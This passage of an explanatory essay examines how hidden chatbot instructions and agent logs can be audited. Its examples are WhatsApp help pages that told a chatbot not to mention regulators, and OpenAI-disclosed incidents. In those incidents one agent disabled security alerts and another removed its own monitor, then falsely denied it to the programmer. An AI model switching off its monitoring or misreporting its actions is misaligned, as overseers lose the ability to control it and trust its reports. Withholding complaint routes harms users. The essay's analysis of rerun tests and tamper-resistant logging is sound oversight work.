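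Anyone with a WhatsApp account could have gathered some evidence while the notes were still on the pages. They could have asked the chatbot several times where a locked-out user could complain. If it never named a regulator, that would be consistent with the rule, but a chatbot without the rule might also fail to mention one. Saltman could have learned more by asking directly whether European users may complain to the Irish commission, since a model without the rule would very likely say yes.

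The text disappeared from all 80 pages between 15 and 18 October. WhatsApp had described the bug as the notes being visible in the pages' code, which could be fixed without taking them away from the chatbot. The removal may therefore have made an investigation harder without changing the chatbot. Outsiders can't tell whether WhatsApp dropped the instructions, reworded them or moved them somewhere private.

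The case is another reason for WhatsApp to record the text of each retrieved page and not just its address. Someone who opened the address in a browser would see an ordinary help page, even on a day when the chatbot received the extra lines.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

OpenAI couldn't explain two incidents it disclosed on 20 October 2026, even though it knew both the agents' instructions and what the agents did. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that on 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol turned off security alerts during an internal coding job. Its instructions prohibited it from sending messages on the workplace chat app. Three days later, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor during another job and told the programmer that it hadn't. OpenAI didn't rank the incidents among its most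 severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

OpenAI considered whether the agents had been overzealous in following ordinary instructions or had some tendency to evade monitoring, but found no satisfying answer. The ban on chat messages makes the first explanation plausible for the first agent, which may have treated an alert as a kind of message, much as the small models applied a rule about "velvet" to a note containing "velvetwood". But a log containing the ban and the disabled alerts is equally consistent with an agent that would have disabled them without the ban.

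Rerunning the agent without the ban, in a sealed-off copy of the system, could help show whether the ban explains why it disabled the alerts. If the agent disabled them about as often without the ban, the instruction would be a poor explanation and the result would be more worrying. A large difference would show that the behaviour depended on the ban, but not what the agent was "trying" to do.

The second agent's denial is an extreme case of the problem with self-attribution. A model that omits an influential instruction from its explanation may have no access to the reason for its answer, but this agent gave a false account of an action it had just taken. OpenAI could contradict it only because other evidence showed what the agent had done.

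These cases also cast doubt on an assumption behind every log of an agent's actions, that the agent can't affect the log. OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents starting software with monitoring switched off. For such a run, a missing alert doesn't show that the agent complied, and in Zhao's terms a claim that it complied throughout would be undecidable. The second writer therefore has to be inaccessible to the agent as well as outside the harness, and it should record when monitoring stops.

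### How the evidence came out

None of the reports on these incidents mentions a court or regulator obtaining a system prompt or its history of changes. The public evidence came from companies' statements, prompts that xAI chose to publish, and text that WhatsApp published by mistake. The Grok case of July 2025 would help a lawyer draft a demand for such records. A request for "the system prompt" might have produced the file on GitHub, which didn't contain the lines that xAI blamed. A better request would cover everything the harness added to the input during the relevant hours, along with the model version and the log of changes to the code. It would also include the results of any removal tests, since xAI's three lines are known to matter only because the company ran such tests.

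These incidents show that someone can change a live prompt without approval, that software can add instructions nobody meant to use, and that a model can get worse while its prompt stays the same. They can't show how common these failures are, because publicly known failures aren't a fair sample. Grok had three incidents in less than five months, which may mean that xAI was unusually careless. But Grok also posts its replies where millions of people can read them, so its failures are much harder to miss than those of an assistant that talks to one customer at a time.

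Rules that keep something out of an answer are probably the most underreported. A user who asks about baseball and gets an answer about South Africa notices the problem at once, but the mortgage customer learned about interest-only loans just because another lender mentioned them. WhatsApp's instructions also kept something out of answers, and they came to light through a bug rather than a complaint about an answer.

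Redact counted two instruction blocks out of 102 that barred any mention of regulators or privacy law. This is the only figure from these incidents that has a denominator, but nobody outside WhatsApp knows how many conversations included either block, or how many users would have heard about the regulator without it.
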